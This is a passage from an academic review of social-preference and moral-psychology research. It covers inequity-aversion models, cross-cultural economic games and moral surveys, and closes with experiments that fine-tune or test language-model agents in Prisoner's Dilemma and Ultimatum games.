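Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004) responded to the Berlin results in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*. They argue that the findings depend on the choice of participants, who were economics students. They add that economics students learn in their first semester that efficiency is desirable, and they found a much weaker preference for it among non-economists.

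The point about teaching is less convincing than the one about who chooses economics, because Engelmann and Strobel ran their sessions in the first weeks of the course. Charness and Rabin's data also allow a small check. Most of their Barcelona participants studied economics or business, while those in Berkeley came from a wider range of subjects, and the two groups were almost equally willing to pay 25 to give someone else 350. But most participants in both groups were students.

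Results differ in samples of the general population. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) cites a study of 3,500 people in a German internet panel, about two-thirds of whom disliked both having more than others and having less. It also cites earlier work in which young and highly educated people showed less inequity aversion than others. The strongest experimental evidence against Fehr and Schmidt's formula therefore comes from young, highly educated participants, the people it describes worst.

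### Three types among 174 students

Even among students, an average can hide opposite motives. Bruhin and colleagues had 174 Swiss university students choose repeatedly between two ways of dividing money. They used a statistical method that sorts people into types without defining the types in advance. Three types gave the clearest sorting and stayed much the same over time, whereas models with two or four types were unstable.

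They report how much each type would pay to change the other person's payoff by $1. If someone would pay p dollars to give another person $1, the weight w in the mixture formula is p/(1 + p), which gives the last two columns:

| Type | Share | When ahead | When behind | w when ahead | w when behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong altruists | about 40% | Pays 86 cents to give $1 | Pays 19 cents to give $1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
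| Moderate altruists | about 50% | Pays 15 cents to give $1 | Pays 7 cents to give $1 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Behindness-averse | about 10% | Pays nothing significant | Pays 78 cents to take away $1 | about 0 | −3.5 |

No purely selfish type appeared, and no type disliked both kinds of inequality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used by Tennant and colleagues, a player stops wanting to exploit a cooperator if their w when ahead exceeds 1/3, and stops wanting to defect against a defector if their w when behind exceeds 1/3. By these figures, strong altruists would cooperate with someone they trusted and defect against someone they didn't, while the other 60% would defect either way. These proportions describe only one group of students, but a modeller could use them for a mixed population in place of the distributions that McKee and colleagues chose for convenience.

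This study is also the best support for simple formulas. Bruhin and colleagues used the three types to predict what the same people would do in ten trust games, in which one player can reward another for trusting them, and in two games with rewards and punishments. The predictions used 12 numbers, four per type, and were almost as good as those from separate estimates for each of 160 people, which used 640. They were also much better than predictions from demographic and personality data alone.

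The formula's one clear error was implying that behindness-averse people would never repay trust, when in fact they did if the cost was moderate. The formula also isn't based purely on payoffs, because two of its four numbers measure how people respond to kind or unkind treatment, though these mattered less than the other two. The average participant would pay 33 cents to give $1 to someone who had less, and at most 50 cents if that person had previously been kind.

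### The same money, different choices

Charness and Rabin found that people's choice between two outcomes can depend heavily on what happened earlier, which it would not if they cared only about payoffs. About half of the participants in role B accepted 375 instead of 400 so that another participant, A, would get 750 instead of 400. When A had first turned down 550 for each of them to give B this choice, only 7% in Barcelona and 18% in Berkeley did so. They call this "concern withdrawal", meaning that people stop making sacrifices for someone who has been unwilling to make one.

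Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, review other results that no formula based only on the available payoffs can explain:

- Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that responders were more likely to refuse a split of 8 and 2 if the proposer could have offered 5 and 5 than if the only alternative was 10 and 0.
- List and Bardsley, in separate experiments, let dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it. Some people who would otherwise have given something now kept what they had.
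- Some dictators who gave money when they had to play would have preferred to avoid the game altogether.
- In a game where one player sends another a message, some people told the truth even when a lie would have earned both players more.

The last result is a real version of the car sale in which a lie leaves nobody worse off. Every payoff-based agent would lie in this case, but some people don't. The taking experiments resemble Brown's 80% rule because adding an option changes how people see the existing ones. Someone who keeps all the money may look selfish when the only alternative is to give some away, but restrained when they could also have taken more.

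As Capraro and Perc describe it, Krupka and Weber measured this change by asking people to rate each possible action from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate, and paying those who matched the most common rating. The payment encouraged people to report the standard they thought others held. Participants rated keeping everything as far less inappropriate when the dictator could also have taken money.

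Krupka and Weber then compared two versions of the Dictator Game. In one, the dictator started with $10 and could give some away. In the other, the money started out evenly divided, and the dictator could give or take. The dictators were more generous in the second version, and people rated taking money as far less appropriate than not giving it. Krupka and Weber expressed the idea in a formula:

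$$u_i(a) = v_i(\pi_i(a)) + \gamma_i\, N(a)$$

Here π is the player's own payoff from action a, v is how much the player values that money, N is how appropriate people think the action is, and γ is how much the player cares about appropriateness. This norm-based preference is broadly similar to the kind agent's reward, but the numbers for N come from a survey instead of the designer.

### Relabelling the options

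Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested whether a description alone could change people's choices. In their trade-off game, a player can give 13 cents each to themselves and two others, or take 15 cents and give the others 23 and 13. The first option is equal, and the second has the larger total.

Half of the 498 participants in the first study read that everyone started with 13 cents and that they could "be nice" by choosing the larger total. The rest read that the unequal amounts were the starting point and that they could "be nice" by giving up 2 cents to restore equality. In the first version, 5.6% chose equality, compared with 47.2% in the second.

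In a second study, 379 participants chose between equality and a larger total, and also played the Dictator Game. When the instructions called equality "nice", people who chose it gave away 40% of their money, and the others gave 19%. When the instructions called the larger total "nice", people who chose equality gave 17%, and the others gave 30%. Generous people therefore tended to choose whichever option the instructions presented as right, rather than consistently favouring equality or a larger total.

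Capraro and Rand also tested other explanations. Telling participants that four of the five previous players had chosen a particular option made little difference, so people were not simply copying others. The pattern also remained when the selfish choice in the Dictator Game was to take money, which suggests that participants were not just favouring active choices over passive ones.

Tappin and Capraro (2018) nevertheless argue, in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, that the design does not separate concern for the total from self-interest, because the option with the larger total also pays the chooser 2 cents more. The design may also fail to separate a wish to do good from a wish to look good, because the instructions told participants which option was nice, and someone eager to please the experimenters would follow that hint and also give more in the Dictator Game. Capraro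 and Rand gave the hint deliberately, to study how information about right and wrong affects behaviour, but their results fit either wish about equally well. The effect of the labels is well established, and Capraro and Perc list several replications.

### Personal norms and their price

Capraro and Perc conclude that people want to follow their *personal norms*, meaning their own standards of right and wrong. Their formula resembles Krupka and Weber's:

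$$u_i(a) = v_i(\pi_i(a)) + \mu_i\, P_i(a)$$

P is how right player i personally thinks the action is, and μ is how much player i cares about doing what is right. The model uses personal norms rather than social ones partly because of an experiment in which advice about what others approve of made dictators more generous only when their choices were public. In another experiment, asking people what they thought was morally right raised their donations to charity by 44%.

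The formula covers more behaviour than Fehr and Schmidt's, but it needs more information. With values for α and β, an economist can predict behaviour in a game nobody has played. To use P, an economist must first ask people how right each action is, in the exact words of the game, because changing one word can change the answers. Capraro and Perc acknowledge this and suggest that software might one day estimate P from the emotional tone of the instructions.

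They also acknowledge an exception. Capraro, Rodriguez Lara and Ruiz Martos (2020) used the trade-off game to test whether moral preferences drive cooperation in the Stag Hunt, and found that the main motive was concern for the total payoff.

Separating P from μ is useful because people can behave differently while agreeing about what is right. Capraro and Rand asked 369 people who did not play the games for their moral views. Of these, 81% said that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma was right, and 89% said the same of giving half in the Dictator Game. Yet in their first two studies, which recruited from the same website, most people did not cooperate and the average gift was well below half. Much of the variation in behaviour in these games therefore probably comes from how much people will pay to do what they consider right. The three types that Bruhin and colleagues found need not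 hold three different moral views, because differences in selfish and generous behaviour alone do not show moral disagreement.

### What if everyone did the same?

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed another moral motive in 2013, which they called *Homo moralis*. For two players in symmetric positions, its utility is

$$u(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here x is the player's own action, y is the partner's action and π is the player's own payoff. The second term is what the player would earn if the partner acted in the same way. A player with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 always chooses the action that would be best if both players took it. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives:

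| Outcome for the player | Game payoff | With weight κ |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 4 | 4 − 2κ |
| Cooperates with a defector | 1 | 1 + 2κ |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 |

Once κ is above 1/2, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. A large enough share of the partner's reward has the same effect, but for a different reason, since the player with κ doesn't care about the partner's payoff.

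The two motives lead to different behavior in the weak-link game. Prosocial agents did poorly in it because working harder than the least active member helps nobody. A player who considered only what would happen if everyone worked hard would work hard anyway.

The formula is closer to Kant than the "deontological" reward of Tennant and colleagues, because it depends on what would happen if others acted in the same way. But it measures this by the player's own earnings, while Kant's test is whether a principle could coherently apply to everyone. It also cannot favour honesty in the car sale if both people would earn the same when everyone lied.

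*Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (Van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024) used people's choices in social dilemmas to estimate Kantian concern together with payoff-based preferences. Two or three types described the participants well, and every type combined some Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead, a dislike of being behind, or both.

Bruhin and colleagues had found no type that disliked both. The two studies used different games and people, but they also used different formulas, which can affect which types appear. Researchers who use a model without a Kantian term have to attribute Kantian behaviour to something else. Bruhin and colleagues raise a similar point about an earlier study, which found a lot of inequity aversion with a model that did not allow for altruism. The number of motives researchers report depends partly on which motives they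 put in the formula.

### Small sums and strangers

The sums in these experiments were small, which makes the results harder to interpret. Someone who gives away 4 of 10 cents may have a strong sense of fairness or may just not care about 4 cents. Capraro and Rand's participants gave up 2 cents to restore equality, and Engelmann and Strobel's gave up at most a few marks. Engelmann and Strobel expect that large sums would change people's decisions, but they see no obvious reason why the relative importance of the motives would change.

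Anonymity keeps concerns about reputation out of the experiment, but it also prevents players from favouring a sister or repaying a friend, so these games cannot measure the weights on kin and group in the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. The players usually haven't earned the money. Engelmann and Strobel gave all participants the same task so that everyone would be equally entitled to the money, which leaves no room for disagreement about what people deserve.

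A one-round game also has no history, so a player cannot keep a promise or betray someone who cooperated last time. Such a betrayal is the only wrong that the deontological agent recognises. A single choice also cannot show a lasting virtue. Correlations between games, like those Capraro and Rand found, are some initial evidence of one, but Capraro and Rand measured both games in a single session.

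When Capraro and Perc wrote their review, they knew of only one study, the one on charitable donations, that had tested how personal norms affect decisions with consequences outside the laboratory. Also, in most of these experiments, participants decided how to share a small gain. None of the participants had to decide whether to turn in a guilty friend or harm one person to save several, and moral theories disagree far more about such cases than about how to divide ten dollars.

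## Surveys and field experiments on moral disagreement

Most of the volunteers in those laboratory experiments were students in rich countries, so their choices cannot show whether people elsewhere would choose differently, or whether moral disagreement lies mostly within societies or between them. To find out, researchers have run the same games elsewhere and asked people what they think is right. Neither method measures moral views perfectly, because choices in a game also depend on how players expect others to react, and people give up nothing by stating a judgement.

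### Ultimatum offers in 15 societies

*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports on games played in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers in 12 countries. The main evidence comes from 564 pairs who played one anonymous round of the Ultimatum Game. The stake was at least a day's wages, so the results don't depend on people giving away trivial sums.

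Students usually offer 40% to 45% on average and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. The small-scale societies varied much more:

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
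| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

The highest average offer, 57%, came from the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, and the lowest, 25%, from the Quichua of Ecuador. Purely selfish proposers who expected their partners to be selfish too would offer the smallest possible amount, but such offers were not common in any society. Responders in about half of the societies accepted nearly every offer, as selfish players would, although in some of these societies nobody had made a low offer.

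Fehr and Schmidt's formula can represent some of this variation if Hadza responders have higher envy weights than Machiguenga ones. But the Au and Gnau also refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. A responder who accepts $6 out of $10 is $2 ahead, so accepting is worth 6 − 2β. Refusing is worth 0, so it is the better choice only if the guilt weight β is above 3. Fehr and Schmidt limit β to less than 1, which means a responder should accept every offer above half.

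Henrich and colleagues look for the explanation in daily life. In Au and Gnau villages, accepting a gift creates a strong obligation to repay it, perhaps at a bad time or by taking the giver's side in a dispute, so people often turn down large gifts they did not ask for. The games were anonymous, so nobody could have collected such a debt, but players may have brought the habit with them. Other behaviour resembled local customs too. The Orma of Kenya named one game after the *harambee*, a village collection for a road or school, and gave generously. The Hadza share meat but often complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak their catch into camp.

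Proposers may be generous only because they fear a refusal, so their offers do not directly measure fairness. In six groups, proposers behaved as if they had guessed the highest offer anyone might refuse and added a little. Recipients cannot refuse in the Dictator Game, and in the three societies where researchers ran it, people still gave 20% to 32% on average. Few or none gave nothing, whereas giving nothing is the most common choice among students.

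### Differences between societies and within them

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people depend on cooperation outside the family and by how far they take part in markets and larger communities. The two rankings accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. The field researchers produced several of the rankings by standing in a line and changing places until everyone agreed on the order, a method Henrich and colleagues admit is subjective. They also cannot say whether markets make people more generous or whether generous people find it easier to build markets. Within societies, people who did more wage work or grew more crops for sale did not consistently offer more.

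Membership of a society explained only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, a less prominent figure but one that matters more for the choice between mixed and uniform populations. The remaining 88% includes misunderstandings and chance as well as real differences in preferences, so it does not measure moral disagreement. Still, a model with one typical agent per society would miss most of the variation in how people play.

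Averages can hide these differences. In public goods games, players decide how much money to leave in a common fund, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among them. Students at the University of Michigan contributed 43% on average and the Tsimane 54%. But 33% of the students contributed nothing and 26% contributed everything, compared with 5% and 1.5% of the Tsimane. The rules differed slightly between the two groups, so the comparison is rough. Still, a modeller who matched only the averages could give both populations the same kind of agent, even though many of the students seem to be at the extremes and most of the Tsimane in between.

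A society may also be too large a unit of comparison. In the biggest Hadza camp, people offered 40% on average, compared with 27% in the smaller camps, even though people often move between camps. The Achuar and Quichua of one Ecuadorian community live together and intermarry, and the experimenter paired them at random, but Achuar proposers offered 43% and Quichua proposers 25%.

The methods also varied between sites. One researcher explained the game to the Aché by comparing it with dividing the fat of a hunted animal, which may have encouraged equal offers. Some samples were tiny, with only ten pairs among the Kazakhs of Mongolia. However, differences in method can't explain all the variation in offers. A single researcher used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, who offered 26% on average, and with students in Los Angeles, who offered 48%.

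### Punishing people who cooperate

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared more similar people, 1,120 university students in 16 participant pools around the world. They played in groups of four. Each player started a round with 20 tokens and could invest any number in a project that paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token invested. If all four invested everything, each got 32 tokens, but investing a token lowered a player's own earnings by 0.6 tokens. Groups played ten rounds like this and ten in which members could also punish each other after seeing everyone's contributions. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

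In every place, people punished members who contributed less than they did, and the amount of punishment varied only modestly between places. Places differed much more in *antisocial punishment*, which means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Muscat and Athens. In some places, people punished generous members as harshly as free riders.

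| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When punishment was possible, participants contributed less in places with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 groups). The chance to punish increased cooperation in 11 places and made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase, so a modeller who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the chance to punish increases cooperation everywhere.

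Inequity aversion cannot easily explain antisocial punishment, in which members punish those who contributed more than they did. Everyone receives the same share of the project, so a member who contributes less ends up ahead. Each point that member uses to punish a higher contributor costs 1 token and destroys 3, which widens the gap by 2. A spiteful preference can explain this, because someone willing to give up more than a third of a token to stop another player from earning one would pay 1 token to destroy 3.

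Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is the more likely motive. Across the whole sample, people who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but in this game high contributors were the most likely suspects. An agent that compares running totals, as Hughes and colleagues' agents do, might seem vengeful too, because fines could leave it behind and make it envious. But it would mainly attack free riders, who are usually the furthest ahead, while someone seeking revenge would attack the suspected punishers.

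Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Both measures describe whole countries, so they are weak evidence about why particular students punished as they did. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, including competitiveness, resentment of people who seem too good, and dislike of anyone who behaves differently from the group.

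### Children who refuse treats

People seem to learn some of these differences while growing up. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept or refuse a division of sweets or other small treats, and if that child refused, neither got anything. In some pairs, the unequal divisions gave the deciding child 1 treat and the partner 4, and in others the reverse. The researchers counted a group as averse to inequality if its children refused unequal divisions more often than equal ones.

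Blake and colleagues found that children in all seven countries they studied came to refuse allocations that gave them less than their partner. This began by the age of 4 to 6 in Canada and the United States, and by about 10 in Mexico. Children in only three of the countries, Canada, the United States and Uganda, also came to refuse allocations that gave them more, and they did so several years later. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which may explain why Uganda resembled the two Western countries, but Blake and colleagues say this needs testing in other Ugandan communities.

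The pattern fits Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people mind being behind more than being ahead, but the parameter values needed to explain it fit less well. Accepting 1 treat when the partner gets 4 is worth 1 − 3α, so a child refuses if α is above 1/3. Accepting 4 when the partner gets 1 is worth 4 − 3β, so a child refuses only if β is above 4/3. Fehr and Schmidt limit β to 1, which rules this out unless the extra treats are worth much less to the child than the first one. Blake and colleagues suggest that the children had learned a norm of fairness or wanted a good reputation. The reputation explanation is plausible because the partner was sitting opposite.

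They also warn against interpreting a child's refusal to have less than another child as fairness. Such a refusal denies the other child 4 treats, and may have more to do with status or spite. The results also don't show that adults in India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal are happy to have more than others, since an aversion to having more might develop after childhood.

### Moral foundations and politics

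Games with money leave out loyalty, obedience and religious duty. Psychologists have studied these mainly with questionnaires, often based on *moral foundations theory*. The theory groups moral concerns into five foundations: care for others, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers matters such as chastity, piety and cleanliness.

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, used moral foundations theory to study political disagreement in four ways. They asked people how relevant various concerns are to morality, had them judge statements and scenarios, tested their reactions to trading a sacred value for something else, and counted words in sermons. In all four studies, liberals relied more on care and fairness than on the other three foundations, while conservatives relied on all five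 more equally. Agreement between such different methods makes it less likely that the wording of one questionnaire produced the result.

Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, argued that conservatives have many moral concerns that liberals do not recognise as moral at all, which would mean the two sides have *differing values*. The two sides could instead have *differing weights*, accepting the same concerns but ranking them differently when they conflict. The 2009 results show that liberals gave some foundations less support than others, which fits differing weights at least as well. To show differing values, researchers would need evidence that many liberals give loyalty, authority or purity no moral weight.

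*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021), a review that developers of moral agents have relied on, describes a similar pattern across countries. Participants from South, East and South-East Asia scored higher on loyalty and purity than those from North America and Western Europe. The review compares the foundations to the sliders of an audio equaliser, which every culture has but sets differently. *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011), which introduced the usual questionnaire, makes the same assumption, calling the five sets of intuitions universally available but variably developed.

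That assumption is hard to test with ratings. Someone can rate all five concerns as extremely important, so the ratings don't show which concerns the person would sacrifice for others. One country's average may also be higher only because people there choose higher numbers or understand a question differently. Critics have found that outside the countries where psychologists developed the questions, they do not always group into the same five foundations, which makes comparisons of national scores unreliable.

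Atari and colleagues (2023) later revised the questionnaire and split fairness into *equality* and *proportionality*, the view that rewards should be in line with contributions. If Ann picks 30 apples and Ben picks 10, equality gives them 20 each and proportionality lets them keep what they picked. An inequity-averse agent can represent only equality.

Other questionnaires measure how readily people treat something as a moral matter. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* (2024) draws partly on answers from 6,665 people at 41 universities in 35 countries and associates this readiness with economic inequality. The sample covers many more countries than Blake and colleagues' but has a familiar weakness, because the researchers recruited participants through universities and their average age was about 22.

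### Choosing who dies

The trolley problem involves a conflict between saving lives and avoiding harm. A runaway tram will kill five workers unless someone sends it down another track, where it will kill one. In a second version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Bentahila and colleagues describe a study of 5,000 people from 18 countries in which 89% said it was acceptable to redirect the tram, but only 11% said the same of pushing the man.

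Both versions offer the same choice between one death and five, so anyone whose preference depends only on how many people die must treat them alike, but most people treated them differently. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* identifies three principles that could explain the difference. People judge harm to be worse when it is a means to an end rather than a side effect, when it comes from an action rather than a failure to act, and when it involves physical contact. The paper reports that these principles hold for Russian and Western participants, for men and women, and in different age groups.

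Bentahila and colleagues take the trolley results as a sign of a universal "moral grammar", a set of unconscious rules that all people share. The percentages don't justify this conclusion, because countries can differ even when a large majority agrees overall. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* found that gender, age and East–West differences explained some of the variation around the three shared principles.

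Awad and colleagues (2018) used the Moral Machine website to collect about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories on whom a self-driving car should spare. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The countries fell into three broad clusters, which Awad and colleagues called Western, Eastern and Southern, and these differed mainly in how strong these preferences were. For example, the preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster.

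Critics object that forced choices between victims reveal little about ordinary morality. Hardly anyone faces such a choice, and the website gave visitors no way to say that age should not matter or that the car should choose at random. A person who thinks all lives count equally still had to pick a victim. Visitors also chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. The experiment is good evidence that people respond differently to the same dilemma, but weaker evidence that they disagree about how to treat each other in daily life. On more familiar questions, Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) report that Iranian and American judgements are mostly similar.

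These dilemmas also specify exactly what will happen and why. In real life, people have to decide how much a person's intentions matter. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that courts and ordinary people in the United States and Europe pay close attention to intentions, but that this may not be typical worldwide. If societies differ in this, they could agree that an accident caused harm and still disagree about whether anyone did wrong.

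### Seven rules in 60 societies

The strongest case for shared morality comes from Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, whose study Bentahila and colleagues summarise. They start from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and derive seven kinds of behaviour that people should regard as good:

- helping family
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
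- respecting superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting other people's property

They then searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies in six regions of the world for moral judgements of these behaviours. The judgements were almost always favourable. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most societies, and they were as common outside the West as within it.

This is good evidence against the idea that societies have entirely different moralities, but it does not show that they agree about what to do. An anthropologist could correctly record that two societies both value fairness and helping family, yet the societies could still disagree about whether a manager should hire a cousin or a better-qualified stranger. A society that gives family a weight of 0.7 and fairness 0.3 would favor the cousin, while one with the reverse weights would favor the stranger.

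The evidence for shared values is compatible with the evidence for disagreement. Curry and colleagues asked whether people approve of a behaviour, while people usually disagree when two approved behaviours conflict. A study of how people weigh values has to make them choose between those values. The test of sacred values by Graham and colleagues comes closer to this than a questionnaire that asks people to rate each value separately.

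A formula can represent a value that someone rejects by giving it a weight of zero, but the modeller first has to know that the value exists. Kohlberg's influential theory of moral development, for instance, centred on justice and individual rights, and critics say that it classed people who reasoned from duty and tradition as less mature. Research on purity helped to widen the list of values that researchers recognised. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes how work with Brahmins in India drew attention to moral rules about sex, religion, the body and food. According to Bentahila and colleagues, people in India and Brazil also see moral significance in some actions that Americans regard as personal choices or social conventions. Such disagreement about which actions are moral matters is better evidence for differing values than a lower score on a questionnaire.

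Some moral disagreements are about who counts as a person, rather than about values or their weights. Bentahila and colleagues use the example of abortion, where some societies do not regard a fetus as a complete human being and others regard abortion as murder. Both may hold that killing a person is wrong and give this rule the same weight. In a model, their disagreement would be about whose welfare to include.

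### Disagreement among philosophers

Tennant and colleagues cite the debate between the three moral frameworks as evidence of moral diversity, and that debate is unsettled. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, each framework attracted roughly a third of respondents, and some accepted more than one. Despite disagreeing about theory, more than half of respondents said they would redirect the trolley, and more than half said they would not push the man.

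Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that three moral theories agree when each is put in its best form. He starts with a version of Kant's idea, that everyone should follow the principles that everyone could rationally want all people to accept. Parfit argues that these are the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, because each person has strong reasons to want things to go well and no stronger reason to choose anything else. Following those principles is *rule consequentialism*. He then argues that nobody could reasonably reject them, which is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test of right and wrong. Parfit compares the three theories to climbers going up the same mountain from different sides.

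Critics reply that Parfit reaches agreement by changing the theories. A utilitarian who judges each act by its own results, as the simulated utilitarian agent does, may break a promise that rule consequentialism says to keep. Virtue ethics is not one of the three theories he combines, and many Kantians reject his version of Kant. His argument is also about what people would believe if they reasoned well, so it does not predict that people already agree.

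If Parfit is right, agents based on different moral theories may need the same reward function, though agents modeled on two people who accept the same theory may need different ones if those people apply it differently. The number of theories philosophers defend is therefore a poor guide to how many kinds of agent a simulation needs.

### What payoffs could represent

Since a payoff-based preference can weight people differently but ignores promises, rules and intentions, the research on how people differ divides as follows:

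| Difference between people or societies | Could a payoff-based preference represent it? |
|---|---|
| How much people give to a stranger | Yes, with different weights on the stranger's payoff |
| Whether people refuse low offers | Partly. Envy can produce refusals, but it takes no account of why the offer was low |
| Whether people refuse offers above half | No, if the guilt weight stays below 1 |
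| Whether people punish cooperators | Partly. It can represent spite, but not revenge against suspected punishers |
| When children begin to refuse having less than a partner | Yes, if envy grows with age |
| Whether children refuse having more than a partner | Only with a guilt weight above Fehr and Schmidt's limit |
| How much people favour family and group | Yes, if the weights depend on relationships |
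| Equal shares or shares in proportion to work | It can represent equal shares. Proportional shares require a record of who contributed what |
| How strongly people prefer to spare more lives or younger ones | Yes, if survival counts as a payoff and the weights depend on age |
| How much people value loyalty, authority and purity | Only where these affect who receives what, and not where they concern obedience, sex or food |
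| How much intentions matter | No |

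## Experiments with language-model agents

A designer who wants a simulated agent to take loyalty, intentions or broken promises into account has to program a variable for each. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can work from a written description. For example, researchers can tell it that two business partners have signed a contract and ask what it will do. This lets researchers include many more moral considerations in a game, but makes it harder to tell why the agent made its choice.

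### How a language model becomes a player

The researcher writes a prompt that explains the rules, the payoffs and any previous moves, then asks for the next move. A program turns the model's reply into an action, calculates the payoffs and puts the result into the next prompt.

A language model gets no reward in the sense used so far unless the researcher also trains it. Otherwise, the payoffs are just numbers in the prompt, and higher payoffs do not change the model. Its "preference" is a pattern in its choices, which may come from the text it learned from or from later training in which people rated its answers. A researcher can also write a preference into the prompt, for example by telling the model to care only about its partner.

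The remaining option is *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on examples or rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning on examples. The researchers calculated the best moves for a selfish player and for *Homo moralis*, a player who considers what would happen if everyone did the same. They then trained GPT-4o to reproduce each set of moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players take turns.

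### Fine-tuning on moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, instead used rewards to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, using proximal policy optimisation. The model played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat or against a second model that was also being trained. They trained each version for 1,000 episodes, with five random seeds.

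The rewards came from their earlier simulations: the model's own payoff, the total payoff (utilitarian), or a penalty for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated (deontological). A fourth reward combined the model's own payoff with this penalty, which was now 3 points. The model lost 6 points for a reply that was not a legal move.

The model trained on its own payoff learned to defect against tit-for-tat. This is a poor long-term strategy, because tit-for-tat defects in return. The training probably taught the model to maximise the reward for each move separately.

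The deontological model almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated, and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. The model with the combined reward cooperated about half the time but also avoided defecting against cooperators. This fits its reward formula, since defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point in the earlier payoffs but incurs a 3-point penalty.

Tennant and colleagues tested whether a model could unlearn selfishness by training it on its own payoff for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. It became more cooperative, though less so during training than models trained only on the moral reward. In later tests, both kinds of model played similarly.

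The other tests used four new games, new names for the actions and a partner that moved at random. The deontological model kept to its norm in all of them. It mostly defected after its partner defected, much like tit-for-tat. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where the total payoff was highest if players defected. It had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total, and in that game it acted like the kind agent from the earlier simulations.

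This is the clearest evidence that fine-tuning on a moral reward need not teach the principle behind it. Two other results support this. The models often repeated their learned pattern of moves when given unrelated prompts with no payoffs, and swapping the meanings of the two action names from training changed their behaviour. *MoralReason* (2025) also argues that the training and test games were too similar to show that the moral strategies generalise. These results all come from one small model from 2024, and a larger one might learn something more general.

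### Offers from 7% to 68%

Other researchers have measured the preferences that models show without moral fine-tuning. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to propose a split in the Ultimatum Game, with stakes from $10 to $10,000 and 50 repetitions of each version. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI:

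| Model | Average offer | Change when advising a person (percentage points) | Change when the responder is a person (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | −10.2 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −1.1 | −23.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | −12.8 | +27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −71.6 | −1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +0.9 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −5.3 | +12.9 |

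Llama 3.3 70B offered nearly everything when it played for itself and about a fifth when it advised a person. Its average is close to the human average of just over 40% only because it combines these two extremes.

In the NBER version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig cite the models' stated reasons as evidence that offers above half reflect the risk of refusal. But in Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder always accepts an equal split, so that risk cannot justify offering more than half. These offers may therefore result from poor reasoning about the responder rather than altruism.

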